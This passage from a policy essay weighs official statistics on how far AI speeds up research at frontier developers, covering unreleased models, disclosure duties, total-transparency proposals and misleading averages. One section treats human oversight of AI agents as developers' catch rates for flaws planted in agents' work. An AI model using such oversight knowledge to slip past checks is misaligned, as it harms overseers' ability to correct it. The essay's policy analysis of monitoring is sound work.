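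The main gap in what the public can learn is unreleased models. As of August 2026, Epoch's benchmarking had shown no recent speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed, but this argument fails once unreleased models are included. Globaia likewise attributes the difference between METR's estimate and an earlier, lower one from Anthropic mainly to newer unreleased models. If developers keep more of their best models for internal use, public benchmarks will become less informative about the pace of progress at a time when knowing it matters more.

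Well-informed outsiders' guesses did not fill this gap. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at benchmarks, revenue and the price of computing power in spring 2026 and judged it too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times that spring, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. These estimates don't all measure the same thing, but they suggest that even specialists needed data from inside the companies.

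Pooled statistics would add most to what the public knows about unreleased models, how much research AI leads at companies that disclose little, and whether people still catch AI's mistakes. The abilities of released models are where they would add least.

### The case for opening more

IFP prefers that developers voluntarily publish most automation figures under their own names. Outside experts could then build and test models of each company's progress, and one company's jump from 20 to 70 percent would be obvious. IFP would legally require public disclosure only on subjects closer to safety, such as risk management and the documents that describe how a model should behave. It would also place staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, inside the companies.

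Company-level data would be more useful to researchers than averages, but publishing it depends on companies volunteering it, and a company whose oversight is failing has little reason to do so. Figures from a named company are also not always informative. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research had to ask what question people had answered to produce Anthropic's reported fourfold productivity gain, and how long they had spent on it. With an official form, every company would at least get the same question.

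Advocates of total research transparency would go much further than IFP. They propose opening nearly all frontier AI research to the public, including code, algorithms and records of experiments, as part of an arms-control deal between the United States and China. Model weights and some data would stay secret. Outsiders could buy computing time in the same data centers and run their own experiments.

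Advocates of total transparency make a serious criticism of any statistical form, which is that officials have to know in advance what to ask. A questionnaire asks developers about the problems they know of without letting officials examine the underlying work, so a danger that nobody has thought of will not appear in the tables. Total transparency would also weaken the incentive to race for better algorithms, because every rival would see them at once.

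The plan would have a very large downside, since its supporters guess, very roughly, that about two-thirds of advances in algorithms would leak to secret projects. They accept this because they think badly informed regulation is more dangerous. The plan also depends on a treaty that does not exist, whereas one government could start a statistical series by itself. Officials can partly answer the criticism by letting auditors investigate anything odd they find in a company's records, even if the form doesn't cover it.

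### Whether legal duties would silence companies

Some people at the 2025 workshop worried that a reporting law could leave the government knowing less. Attendees with government experience praised developers' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could give company lawyers more say over each disclosure, so an engineer who used to answer an official's question over the phone might have to send it to the legal department. A statute could also lock in questions that become outdated within a year, while informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships are easier to change.

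This concern matters because officials rely on those conversations to interpret the information they receive. But it is based on workshop attendees' impressions rather than a measured fall in sharing after a law took effect. Informal sharing also doesn't inform voters, and a company can end it at any time. For example, according to Globaia, Anthropic dropped the planned check on its computing power for safety work before METR had reached any conclusions.

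A narrow duty would probably do the least damage. Legislators could require a few numbers each quarter, leave the definitions to the statistical office so it can update them, and state that the duty doesn't cover informal conversations. If they also barred the use of the answers for enforcement, lawyers would have less reason to intervene.

### False reassurance

A poor statistic can be worse than none if it leads people to relax. If five developers each catch 80 percent of the flaws that testers plant in AI agents' work, and one developer's rate then falls to 20 percent, the average is still 68 percent. Readers would see a moderate decline and not know that one developer was missing four in five planted flaws. As with automation, officials could also publish the number of companies whose rates are below a fixed level.

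Careful wording can also mislead. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic publicly reported in August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

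Official bands could cause the same problem. If one band ran from 1 to 2 and the next from 2 to 3, officials would report a value of 1.97 as "1 to 2", which would look safely low to anyone who treated 2 as the danger level. Officials should put an important threshold in the middle of a band, such as 1.5 to 2.5, so that readers can see when the industry is close to it.

Chan and colleagues point out that people may take more chances if safety research appears to be keeping up.

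A weak series might also displace better disclosure. A developer asked for its own figures could reply that it already reports to the government. Officials could also have a reason to discourage the openness that IFP wants. If the statistical office needs at least three undisclosed figures to protect an average of five, it must withhold the average once three companies publish their own. The law should say that companies remain free to publish, and that the office will drop a pooled figure when named figures make it unnecessary.

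The main reply to these objections is that a regular series can show a trend that a single disclosure can't. METR's access to Anthropic ended in October 2026, and nobody outside the company can count on getting access again three months later. If an official average had stayed near 20 percent for two years and then reached 30, readers would know that something had changed and when to expect the next figure, though not which company's figure had changed.

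Simple figures also reach people who don't read technical reports. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks, a limit that a short summary can easily omit. A statistical office could include such limits in the name of the series, for example "AI-led share of listed research tasks".

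A legislator who noticed a sudden rise could then ask for more than the average. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. Legislators could also make the follow-up automatic. For example, a rise of ten points in a year could require an independent auditor to examine all five companies and report within 60 days on whether the change came from one of them or from the whole industry.
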